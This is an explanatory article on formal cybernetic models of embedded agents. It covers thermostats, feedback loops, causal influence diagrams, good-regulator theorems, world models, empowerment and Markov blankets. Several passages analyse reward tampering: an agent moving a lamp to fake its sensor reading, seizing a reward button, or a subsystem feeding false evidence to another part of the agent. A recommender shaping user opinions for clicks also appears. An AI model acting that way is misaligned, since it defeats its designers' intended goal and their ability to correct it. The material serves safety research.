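# Formal cybernetic models of embedded agents: sensing, internal state, action, self-modification and corrupted feedback

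## What does a cybernetic diagram of an agent show?

A cybernetic model treats an agent and its environment as two halves of a loop. The agent receives information about the environment, updates its memory and picks an action. The action changes the environment, which affects what the agent receives next. A thermostat, a chess program, a recommender system and a person steering a boat all fit this description. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the model to define what it means for an agent to learn or to choose well, and to prove theorems about idealised agents that nobody could build.

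Most versions of the model put the agent outside the environment, but real agents are part of it. A robot's camera, memory chips and program are physical objects, and so is the device that scores its work. Both the robot's actions and outside events can change all of these. Such an agent is called an *embedded agent*. The theory of embedded agents is about which results of the standard model still hold for them, and when they have reason to rewrite their own goals or tamper with their own scores.

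### A thermostat in numbers

Feedback devices are much older than cybernetics. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback control, begins with Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, whose water clock kept its tank at a constant level much as a toilet cistern does. James Watt's governor of 1788 used two spinning weights that swung outward when a steam engine ran too fast, reducing its steam supply. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that purposeful behaviour in animals and machines has the same circular structure. *The Birth of Cybernetics* calls that generalisation the founding move of the field, which takes its name from the Greek for steersmanship.

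Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, defines negative feedback as the ability of a mechanism to receive information about the result of its own action, calculate a correction from the distance between that result and a goal, and act to reduce the distance. A thermostat does this with very few parts. Take a room at temperature T, a target of 20 degrees and a sensor that reads s. At each step the device heats or cools the room by half the gap between the target and the reading:

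T(next) = T + 0.5(20 − s)

With an accurate sensor, s equals T. A room that starts at 16 degrees goes to 18, 19, 19.5 and 19.75, and closes in on 20. If the sensor reads 3 degrees too high, it reads 19 when the room is at 16, so the device adds only half a degree. The room goes to 16.5, 16.75 and 16.875 and settles at 17, where the sensor reads 20 and the heating stops. The loop always drives the reading to its target, so the room settles at whatever temperature produces that reading.

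A weak heater does less harm. If the device closes only a quarter of the gap at each step, the room climbs more slowly, through 17 and 17.75, but it still approaches 20. Wiener, in *Cybernetics* (1948), derived this tolerance for a motor with gain A. A multiplier λ scales the motor's output, and a subtractor takes the result away from the original input X. The motor therefore receives X − λ × output, and solving for the output gives

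output = X × A / (1 + λA)

Feedback largely corrects for faults in the motor but barely corrects for faults in the measurement. If the motor's gain, A, is 100 and λ, which belongs to the measuring side of the loop, is 1, the output is 0.990 times X. Halving A to 50 reduces the output only to 0.980 times X, but if λ is 10 per cent too high, the output falls to about 0.901 times X.

Feedback can also fail because it is too strong. If the thermostat corrects by 2.5 times the gap, the room swings from 16 to 26, then to 11, then to 33.5. In Wiener's example of steering by gyrocompass, the gap between the set course and the compass reading moves the rudder. No amount of feedback will hold the ship steady if the gap sets the speed at which the rudder turns, but any amount will if the gap sets the rudder's angle. Ships use an additional loop around the rudder itself to make the gap set the angle.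 The behaviour of a loop therefore depends on which quantity feeds which, and a diagram records these connections.

### Four sets and four maps

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives a general version of the diagram. It assumes a boundary between agent and environment, called "Cartesian" after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. It then defines four sets: the possible states of the environment (E), the possible internal states of the agent (I), the observations that cross the boundary inwards (O) and the actions that cross it outwards (A). Four maps link the sets: observe, orient, decide and execute. Their names are adapted from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), an older model of decision-making.

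A step starts with the environment in state e and the agent in internal state i. The map decide takes i and returns an action a. The map execute takes e and a and gives the probabilities of the next environment state. The map observe takes that new state and gives the probability of each observation. The map orient combines the observation with i to produce the next internal state, and the step repeats.

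In the thermostat, all four maps are simple formulas. For each map, the table also gives a fault that would leave the room at 17 degrees.

| Map | What it links | Working thermostat | Fault that leaves the room at 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| observe | environment state to observation | reading = T | reading = T + 3 |
| orient | observation and old internal state to new internal state | stored value = reading | stored value = reading + 3 |
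| decide | internal state to action | heat = 0.5(20 − stored value) | heat = 0.5(17 − stored value) |
| execute | environment state and action to next environment state | T(next) = T + heat | T(next) = T + heat − 1.5 |

Any one of these faults alone produces the same temperatures (16, 16.5, 16.75 and so on), because 0.5(20 − T − 3), 0.5(17 − T) and 0.5(20 − T) − 1.5 are equal. Someone who saw only the room's temperature could not tell a bad sensor from a corrupted memory, a wrong setting or an open window, although each needs a different repair.

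The framework modifies the partially observable Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent that sees only part of a changing situation, by adding internal states and removing the reward. Without a reward, the modeller has to specify which of the four sets the agent's utility function scores. That choice affects whether the agent could gain by falsifying its own observations.

### Actions, percepts and utility

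Universal AI, the theory of idealised agents that can learn any computable environment, uses a sparser picture. It drops the environment's states and the agent's internal states and keeps only what crosses the boundary. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, call it the standard cybernetic model. In each cycle the agent submits an action a and the environment responds with a *percept* e. (The letter e no longer means an environment state.) Four definitions complete the model:

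- A *history* h is the sequence of actions and percepts so far.
- A *policy* π maps each history to the next action.
- A *belief* ρ takes a history and an action and returns a probability for every possible next percept.
- A *utility function* u gives each history a score between 0 and 1.

The agent aims to maximise a discounted sum of these scores, u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …, where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the histories after one, two and three cycles and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a score in the tenth cycle counts about 39 per cent as much as one in the first, and the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10.

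To compare actions, the theory works backwards from the future. The value of taking action a after history h is

Q(ha) = E[u(hae) + γV(hae)]

Here hae is the history after the percept e arrives, and V(hae) is the expected discounted score from then on if the agent follows its policy. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest attainable Q at every history. The expectation E uses the agent's own belief ρ, so "optimal" means best according to that belief, and an agent with a bad belief can follow an optimal policy and still get a poor result.

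In the standard model, a policy is a fixed rule from histories to actions, so learning does not change the policy. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, revises its estimates after every step and may respond differently to the same situation on Monday and on Friday. The same rule covers both responses because the history is longer on Friday. A change of policy would require replacing the rule, and nothing in the standard model does that.

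In the special case of reinforcement learning, the percept consists of an observation o and a reward r, and the utility of a history is the last reward received. Other utility functions are possible. A knowledge-seeking agent, for instance, gets more utility from a history the less probable it had believed that history to be.

We can turn the thermostat into a reinforcement learner by setting its reward to 1 − |20 − s|/20, where s is again the reading. With the faulty sensor, a room at 17 degrees gives a reward of 1, the maximum, while a room at 20 degrees gives a reading of 23 and a reward of 0.85. An agent that maximises this reward will hold the room at 17, and a more skilled agent will hold it there more exactly. The *intended reward* is the score the designer wants maximised, and the *observed reward* is the score the agent receives in its percept. The feedback is *corrupted* when the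 two differ, whether or not the agent caused the difference.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Causal influence diagrams show which parts of the world an agent would gain by changing, which a loop diagram does not. They unroll the loop in time, with a separate node for each variable at each step, so arrows only run forwards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses three node types: squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the utilities it tries to maximize, and circles for chance nodes, which cover everything else. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still bases its argument on these three categories.

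Solid arrows run into circles and diamonds and represent causal influence. Dotted arrows run into squares and are *information links*, which show what the agent knows when it decides. A policy may depend only on nodes with an information link to the decision. The diagram shows only the model's structure. A full model also specifies the probabilities of each chance and utility node given the nodes that point into it.

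An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn raises its reward. One node can affect another only through a chain of arrows, so influencing a node X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility.

In the diagram of the thermostat with rewards, arrows run from heat to room temperature, from temperature to reading, and from reading to reward. Another arrow runs to the reading from the sensor's offset, which is its 3-degree error. A suitable change in the offset would raise the reward, but no arrow runs from the agent's decision to the offset, so changing it cannot be an instrumental goal. If the agent also has a lamp that it can move next to the sensor, the diagram gains an arrow from the decision to the offset. The offset is then on a path from the decision, through the reading, to the reward,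 so the diagram no longer rules out changing it as an instrumental goal.

If every path from a node to a reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence that node is to make it more informative. This would be true of the old sensor if a separate meter, which the lamp cannot affect, supplied the reward and the sensor only informed the agent's next decision.

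*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves the path rule for diagrams with one decision. Its example is a system that picks posts for a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts shape the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks. To test for an incentive to control opinions, one asks how many clicks today's post would get if the user held the opinions that some other post would have produced. If, under every optimal policy, the expected answer differs from the actual expected clicks, the system has an *instrumental control incentive* on opinions. It has no such incentive on the user's original opinions, because its decision comes too late to affect them, though it might well gain utility if it could set them.

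The paper proposes rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts. This removes the arrow from the shaped opinions to the utility, which removes the incentive to shape them. It works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked before any influence. If the model were trained on users whose opinions had already shifted, its predictions would include that influence.

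By the theorem, if no path through X exists, then no model with that graph has the incentive, whatever its probabilities. If a path does exist, then *some* model with that graph has the incentive, but the system being studied may not. For example, the graph may allow clicks to depend on opinions when in fact they don't. A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal but can never prove that one is present. It also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Whoever draws the diagram has to know what causes what, because the conclusion depends on the arrows being right. These diagrams also handle causal relations that change over time badly, which is a problem for embedded agents because their own actions can change those relations. An agent that acquires a lamp, for instance, adds an arrow to the diagram.

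### What the standard diagram leaves out

In the action-percept cycle, actions affect the environment directly and the agent only through later percepts. Everitt and colleagues call this unrealistic for an agent that is part of its environment, since a machine with versatile actuators usually has some way to damage its own internals or reprogram itself. The four-map diagram can represent some of these effects. If the environment state includes the sensor's offset as well as the temperature, an action can change what the observe map returns. But an action can't change the orient and decide maps, because they are on the agent's side of the boundary and actions directly affect only the environment.

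The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined as an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its percepts and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a "Cartesian dualist", meaning that nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls such a clean separation of agent and environment typical of single-agent reinforcement learning.

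*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. She has no well-defined input or output channels, and she is smaller than her environment. She can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. AIXI resembles Alexei because it reasons about computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of the worlds it considers.

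It is an open question how much the difference matters in practice. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* acknowledges that its boundary does not exist in reality, but expects a capable agent to keep functioning after discovering this, as people did when they learned that they are made of atoms. Demski and Garrabrant worry that developers may build powerful systems using concepts of agency that are wrong for anything inside the world. They do not predict that actual AI systems will fail because they are bad at some puzzle in the survey. They sort the difficulties into four overlapping groups.

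Decision theory comes first, because the usual method of picking the action that leads to the highest reward needs a function from actions to rewards. Alexei has such a function, but Emmy's own choice is a fact about her world that she may be able to work out in advance. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that knows its own source code must take either five dollars or ten. It searches for a proof that taking the five yields more than taking the ten. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Consider the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If the agent proves this sentence, it will take the five, and the sentence will be true, because the five does yield 5 and a false condition implies anything, including the claim about the ten. The agent can therefore prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem states that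 whenever one can prove this about a sentence, one can prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars. No person reasons like this, which Demski and Garrabrant take as a sign that people do something the formal account lacks.

The problems of *world models* arise because Emmy is smaller than the world. Bayesian learning starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with what the agent observes. Its strongest guarantees require the true world to be on the list. Emmy cannot store even one complete candidate, and without the true one, Emmy's beliefs may oscillate forever. To show how self-reference makes this worse, Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who must map an unfinished road while the builders read each draft and deliberately build a different route.

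*Robust delegation* covers an agent that improves itself or builds a more capable successor, which should pursue the original goal even though its predecessor cannot predict what it will do. Formal accounts of the trust this requires face two problems. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, and agents that trust without reasons can put a task off forever. Delegation may also fail to convey the intended goal. If programmers convey it by pressing a reward button, a capable agent gets more reward by taking control of the button, which is one of several ways to tamper with reward.

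An agent made of parts faces the problems of *subsystem alignment*. For example, an agent might have one part that tries to form accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to judge how well things are going. If the judging part grows much more capable, it can improve its results by feeding false evidence to the belief-forming part. This resembles the thermostat's wrong reading, except that the source of the false evidence and the part it misleads are both inside the agent, which the standard diagram shows as a single box.

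## What must the internal state contain?

A thermostat keeps almost no information from one step to the next, far less than a chess program does. Since the 1950s, cyberneticians and control theorists have tried to prove how much internal state a controller needs to succeed. The earliest result concerns only the number of states. According to later results, a successful controller must contain a model of the outside world, and most of the dispute about them is over what "model" means.

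### Counting responses

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the counting argument in 1956 as a game. A disturbance occurs, a regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. Ashby called the number of distinguishable possibilities in a set its *variety*. The regulator does well if the outcomes have little variety.

A dial has four positions, numbered 0 to 3 in a circle. A disturbance sets the dial to one of them, and the regulator can leave it there or turn it forward one step.

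| Disturbance sets the dial to | Outcome if the regulator leaves it | Outcome if the regulator turns it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

A regulator that never turns the dial gets four different outcomes. One that turns it only when it is at 0 or 2 gets two, 1 and 3. No regulator can get fewer, because each outcome appears once in each column, so two responses can bring at most two disturbances to the same outcome. In general, by the *law of requisite variety*, if no outcome appears twice in a column, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

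The law has a second form that uses entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2 bits, and two have 1 bit. Under the same condition on the columns,

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

Under this condition, anyone who knows the response and the outcome can work out the disturbance. To someone who knows only the response, the outcome is therefore as uncertain as the disturbance. Learning the response removes at most H(response) bits of uncertainty about the disturbance, so at least H(disturbance) − H(response) bits remain. If the four disturbances are equally likely, the bound for the dial is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which the better regulator achieves.

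Having enough responses does not guarantee success. If turning the dial moved it to four new positions, 4 to 7, the regulator would still have two responses but could never reduce the number of outcomes below four. The condition on the columns also matters, because a button that reset the dial to 0 from any position would add a column of four zeros. A regulator that always pressed it would get a single outcome without any information about the disturbance.

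A machine whose internal state determines its response cannot give more different responses than it has states. Where the condition holds, a perfect regulator therefore needs at least as many states as there are disturbances. The law doesn't constrain what those states represent.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed much more in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. Designers had treated model-making as one option among several, and the paper's theorem was supposed to show that it was compulsory. In the paper's set-up, the system takes a state s with a fixed probability p(s), the regulator gives response r with probability p(r|s), and s and r together determine an outcome z = ψ(r, s). A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator gives exactly one response to each system state,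 so there is a mapping h from states to responses.

For the proof, suppose the regulator randomises between two responses to the same state, and they lead to different outcomes. It could instead always give the response whose outcome is already more likely overall. That would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, which means the original regulator was not optimal. On the dial, suppose the better regulator tosses a coin at position 1 to decide whether to turn it. Outcomes 1, 2 and 3 then have probabilities 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2, and the entropy is about 1.41 bits. If the regulator always leaves the dial at position 1, the entropy falls to 1 bit. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between responses that have the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call such randomising unnecessary complexity, and without it the regulator gives one response to each state.

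This theorem only weakly supports the slogan. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its actions are "the system's actions as seen through a mapping h", but this mapping can lose all information about the system. On a dial with a reset button, one of the simplest optimal regulators presses the button every time. Its mapping sends all four positions to the same response, so it counts as a model of the dial although its behaviour reveals nothing about the dial. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* makes the same point about constant regulators, and concludes that the theorem is a neat result about entropy that shows little about models. A regulator that copies the system's state to its output can also count as a model. The theorem assumes that the regulator has direct access to the state, so this regulator has nothing to reconstruct.

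Low entropy is also a strange definition of success, because a thermostat that almost always holds a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit has very low outcome entropy. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main theorem "correct but trivial".

The set-up also fits ordinary feedback badly. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to an error from those that respond to its cause. A cow's brain can raise heat production after the blood cools, but usually the skin senses cold air first and heat production rises before the blood cools. Regulation by error can never be perfect, because an error must occur before the regulator acts. Conant and Ashby concentrate on regulation by cause, although they say that the theorem covers both kinds. A reader commenting on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objects that a room thermostat regulates perfectly well without modelling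 anything, while the regulator in the theorem cannot see the outcome. The post's author replies that the set-up is a toy model, useful for the theory of agents but probably not for building thermostats.

### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth looks for conditions under which a regulator must store a model. He first drops the assumption that the regulator sees the system directly. Instead, it receives evidence x about the state s and maximises expected utility. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same posterior (the probabilities for s given the evidence), the regulator faces the same decision problem in both cases. The simplest optimal regulator therefore responds to both in the same way, so its response depends only on the posterior.

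Wentworth was unsure whether this also holds for a regulator that minimises entropy, because the best response to one observation may then depend on the responses to others. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves that it does. Both results concern only behaviour. The regulator acts as if it had computed the posterior, but a lookup table from evidence to responses would act the same way.

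Wentworth has the information arrive in two stages so that the argument covers the regulator's internal state. The regulator first sees x and stores a summary m. It then receives y, which determines the decision problem it faces, and must respond using only m and y.

Suppose the organiser of a village fair reads a barometer on Monday, writes a note and forgets the reading. On Friday a supplier quotes a price for a tent that would prevent £1,000 of rain damage. The tent is worth hiring if it costs less than £1,000 times the chance of rain. If the price were always £350, the organiser would only need to write "hire" or "don't hire". If the price could be anything up to £1,000, a 30 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of rain would need different notes, because at £350 the tent is worth hiring at 40 per cent but not at 30. Two barometer readings that both imply a 30 per cent chance can share a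 note. The shortest adequate note therefore records only the chance of rain.

Wentworth proves the general version: the summary m must be equivalent to the posterior over the system's states, in whatever code the regulator uses. He needs four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, and the regulator has to keep some of it.
- The regulator stores as little as it can while still deciding optimally.
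- For any two different posteriors, some later information would make the best decisions differ.

This is a much stronger model than Conant and Ashby's mapping, but the theorem requires strict conditions. An organiser with plenty of paper could write down the barometer reading itself and work out the chance of rain on Friday. Real agents often have spare memory and rarely decide optimally, so the theorem describes a limit they may only approach.

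### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a separate result that does apply to feedback. In the earlier thermostat example, an open window that costs the room 1.5 degrees at every step leaves its temperature, T, at 17 degrees instead of 20. An engineer can remove the remaining gap by adding a stored number z:

heat = 0.5(20 − T) + z

z(next) = z + 0.1(20 − T)

The stored number is called an *integrator* because it adds up past errors. If z starts at 0 and the room at 17, the room stays at 17 for one step, climbs through 17.3, 17.75 and 18.2, overshoots 20 by about a tenth of a degree, and then settles at 20. The gap is then zero, so z stops changing. Its final value is 1.5, which equals the loss through the window. An integrator cancels any constant loss within the heater's power, since z keeps changing until the gap closes. A fixed extra 1.5 degrees of heat would work for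 this window but not for a larger one.

When the error is zero, the error signal gives the controller no information about the disturbance, so the controller must itself generate the signal that keeps cancelling it. Sontag's *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* states the *internal model principle* roughly as follows: a system that fully adapts to every disturbance in some class must contain a subsystem that can itself generate all of them. For constant disturbances, this subsystem is typically an integrator, whose output stays constant when its input is zero. A disturbance that rises and falls at a fixed frequency requires an oscillator of the same frequency.

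Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the best-known version of the internal model principle in the mid-1970s, for linear systems. It requires regulation to be robust, meaning that it keeps working despite small changes in the system. The principle also covers moving targets. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) shows that a robust controller needs the internal model even when there are no disturbances and it only has to follow a reference signal.

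The model in this principle is a copy of the process that generates the disturbance or target, and this copy can be very simple. The integrator holds one number and no information about the room's size or windows. It also does not protect against a bad sensor. If the sensor reads 3 degrees too high, the integrator drives the reading to 20 and so holds the room at 17.

### Beliefs that an observer can assign

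*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects this engineering notion of a model with the idea that a system's internal states stand for beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the earlier result assumes the controller fully observes what it controls. Their theorem drops that assumption, along with the requirement that the regulator be optimal or simple.

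For example, a heater's only internal state might be a switch. The room warms by one degree per step while the switch is on and cools by one degree per step while it is off. After each step, a sensor reads the new temperature. The switch turns off at 21 degrees, turns on at 19, and otherwise stays as it is. The goal is to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees. Starting from "on at 19", the system moves to "on at 20", "off at 21" and "off at 20", then returns to "on at 19". These four pairs of switch position and temperature form a *regulating set*, because every pair meets the goal and the system never leaves the set once it is in it. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a good regulator if it has at least one non-empty regulating set.

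An observer can also use the set to interpret each internal state as the belief that the room is at one of the temperatures that occur with it. "On" then means "19 or 20" and "off" means "20 or 21". When these beliefs are updated, the new belief may be vaguer than the evidence allows, but it may not rule out anything that the evidence leaves possible. For example, someone who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 and that the heater is running expects 20 or 21 next. If the sensor then reads 21, the switch goes off, and the new belief includes 21. If it reads 20, the switch stays on, and the belief still includes 20.

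The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator of an environment exactly when an observer can assign the agent beliefs about that environment that update consistently and always imply that the goal is met. The proof covers deterministic systems that move in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say that the extension to random systems is not obvious.

The theorem is so general that it also covers agents nobody would credit with a model. A doorstop has a single internal state and holds a door open just by being there. An observer can assign it the belief that the door is in one of its acceptable states, but this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously. They place a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. They don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

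The observer must also choose where the agent ends, what its goal is and which regulating set to use, and different choices lead the observer to attribute different beliefs to the agent. On this account, the model belongs partly to the observer, although the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real features of the system. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers start by building a model, because a device can regulate well with a trivial one.

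### World models recovered from behaviour

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. This is plausible for a heater. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that this claim fails for agents that can pursue many different goals. They dismiss Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem because they don't consider a fixed response to each state real evidence of a model. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action.

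They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully, that the probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy. Goals can be sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. On every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the policy can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

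√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 with 11 sub-goals, 0.07 with 101 and 0.02 with 1,001. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences of sub-goals.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70 per cent of the time. The agent must press it ten times, returning to the button after each press, and may choose between two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. When r is 6, the second goal is more likely to succeed, with a probability of 65 per cent. When r is 7, the first goal is more likely to succeed, with a probability of 62 per cent. An optimal agent therefore switches goals at 7, and its actions reveal the switch. The experimenter can then infer that the door opens between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time.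 Longer sequences narrow this range, but a less competent agent may switch a little too early or too late, which widens it.

An agent that only has to achieve immediate results needs no such knowledge. It can pick the best action without knowing how likely that action is to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover those probabilities from its policy. Wentworth's fair organiser is in a similar position if the tent's price never varies. In both theorems, the agent needs a detailed model because it must be ready for many different tasks.

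Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals. This suggests the result doesn't depend on a strict guarantee for every goal, at least in a small simulated world.

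The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The policy can also lack information about very rare transitions, because the bound allows large relative errors when P is small. Richens and colleagues left open the case where the agent sees only part of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to that case. Researchers still use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that one can view even a plain policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

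### Does the agent have to model itself?

None of these theorems requires it. Conant and Ashby's mapping runs from the system to the regulator, Wentworth's summary concerns the system's state, and the integrator reproduces a loss caused by the window. The transition probabilities of Richens and colleagues describe what follows from an action, but not which action the agent will choose.

Virgo and colleagues come closest, because they allow goals about the agent's own internal state. An animal that keeps its body temperature steady is a good regulator in their sense. But the beliefs that their theorem assigns to the animal are about its environment, and none has to be about its body.

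The assumptions behind the theorem of Richens and colleagues would often fail if the agent's sensors, memory and code were counted as part of the environment, so the theorem can't generally be used this way to show that the agent has a self-model. If the agent can permanently destroy its own sensor, some states can no longer be reached from others. If the sensor is faulty, the agent doesn't observe the state fully. If an action can rewrite the policy, the experimenter has no fixed policy to query.

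## Where does the agent end and the environment begin?

Every result so far requires someone to first draw a boundary between agent and environment. Conant and Ashby named a system and a regulator, and Virgo and colleagues left the choice to an observer. For a robot with a camera, it seems reasonable to draw the boundary around the control program alone, the program and its memory chips, or the whole machine. Researchers have built formal tools for drawing this boundary, which differ mainly in how much of it the user has to specify.

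### The sensorimotor loop

In 1934 the biologist Jakob von Uexküll drew the influences between an animal and its surroundings as a circle. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) equates his drawing with what roboticists call the *sensorimotor loop*. *Higher coordination with less control* (2009) presents the loop as a causal graph over the world W, the sensor S, the memory M and the action A. Its arrows correspond to the observe, orient, decide and execute maps, each now written as a table of probabilities. A device without memory needs only three tables, which *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop* (2015) writes as β(s|w) for the sensor, π(a|s) for the controller and α(w′|w, a) for the world.

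The graph has no separate place for the body, so the modeller has to assign it to either the agent or the environment. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (2014) puts the boundary around the brain and counts the body as part of the outside world. *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* (2015) states a preference for the same boundary, which makes a hopping person's leg muscles part of the environment. This choice matches the usual convention in reinforcement learning, where the environment is everything the agent cannot change at will.

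Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv used the loop in 2005 to measure how much influence an agent has over what it later senses. They called the measure *empowerment*. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives their definition for n steps, with O for the sensor's observation:

empowerment = max over p(a₁ … aₙ) of I(A₁ … Aₙ; Oₙ)

The mutual information I is the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final reading. The maximum runs over all probability distributions over the actions. Empowerment is therefore the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions, through the world, to its own sensor.

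In a deterministic world, the actions fix the reading, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the reading, which is highest when all reachable readings are equally likely. With N reachable readings, empowerment is therefore log₂ N bits. One example is a robot on a three-by-three grid that can move up, down, left or right or stay put, and that stays put if it hits a wall.

| Starting cell | Sensor reads the cell, one step | Sensor reads the cell, two steps | Sensor reads only the column, one step |
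|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits | log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Middle of the left side | log₂ 4 = 2 bits | log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Corner | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits | log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |

The original definition covers only sequences of actions fixed in advance. Later versions let the agent react to what it senses along the way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses one such version to score the influence of a person who shares an environment with a robot. On the grid, reacting would not raise the figures in the table, because the robot can predict every reading.

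The last column of the table shows how much the result depends on the sensor. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where the box is. Pushing the box adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. Empowerment can also be misleadingly high. If the grid robot could turn a dial that set its own reading to any of 16 values and changed nothing else, it would have at least 4 bits of empowerment in every cell.

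Empowerment cannot locate an agent, because computing it requires first specifying which variables are actions and which are readings. It also ignores the rule π that the robot actually follows, because it is a maximum over all ways of choosing actions. A robot that always stands still in the centre therefore has the same empowerment, 2.32 bits, as one that explores. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that empowerment measures only potential influence. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats it as a property of the interface between agent and environment.

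### Markov blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston looks for the boundary in the statistics of the physical system. He uses the *Markov blanket*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for networks of random variables. A variable's blanket is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes it independent of all the rest. It consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. When the organiser of the village fair reads a barometer and writes a note, the barometer separates the note from the weather, so someone who has seen the barometer learns nothing more about the note by looking at the sky.

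Friston divides a system into external, sensory, active and internal states, and the sensory and active states together form the blanket:

p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

According to Karl Friston's *free energy principle*, anything that has a Markov blanket and persists in a steady state behaves as if its internal states were inferring the external ones. If that were true of matter in general, we could use physics alone to find where agents are.

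Friston's best-known illustration, from 2013, is a simulated "primordial soup" of particles that attract and repel one another over short distances. He recorded which particles electrochemically affected which others, picked the eight most densely connected ones as internal, and found their blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones like a cell membrane.

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that the procedure starts by choosing which variables are internal. In their example network of 18 hidden variables, choosing variable 10 gives a blanket of six others, including variable 9. Choosing variable 9 instead gives a different blanket and puts part of the old boundary inside. Friston also had to decide which influences in the soup to count. He counted electrochemical forces but left out Newtonian ones, and Bruineberg and colleagues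 find no justification for this. They add that the blanket's ring shape is unsurprising, since the forces counted were mostly short-range.

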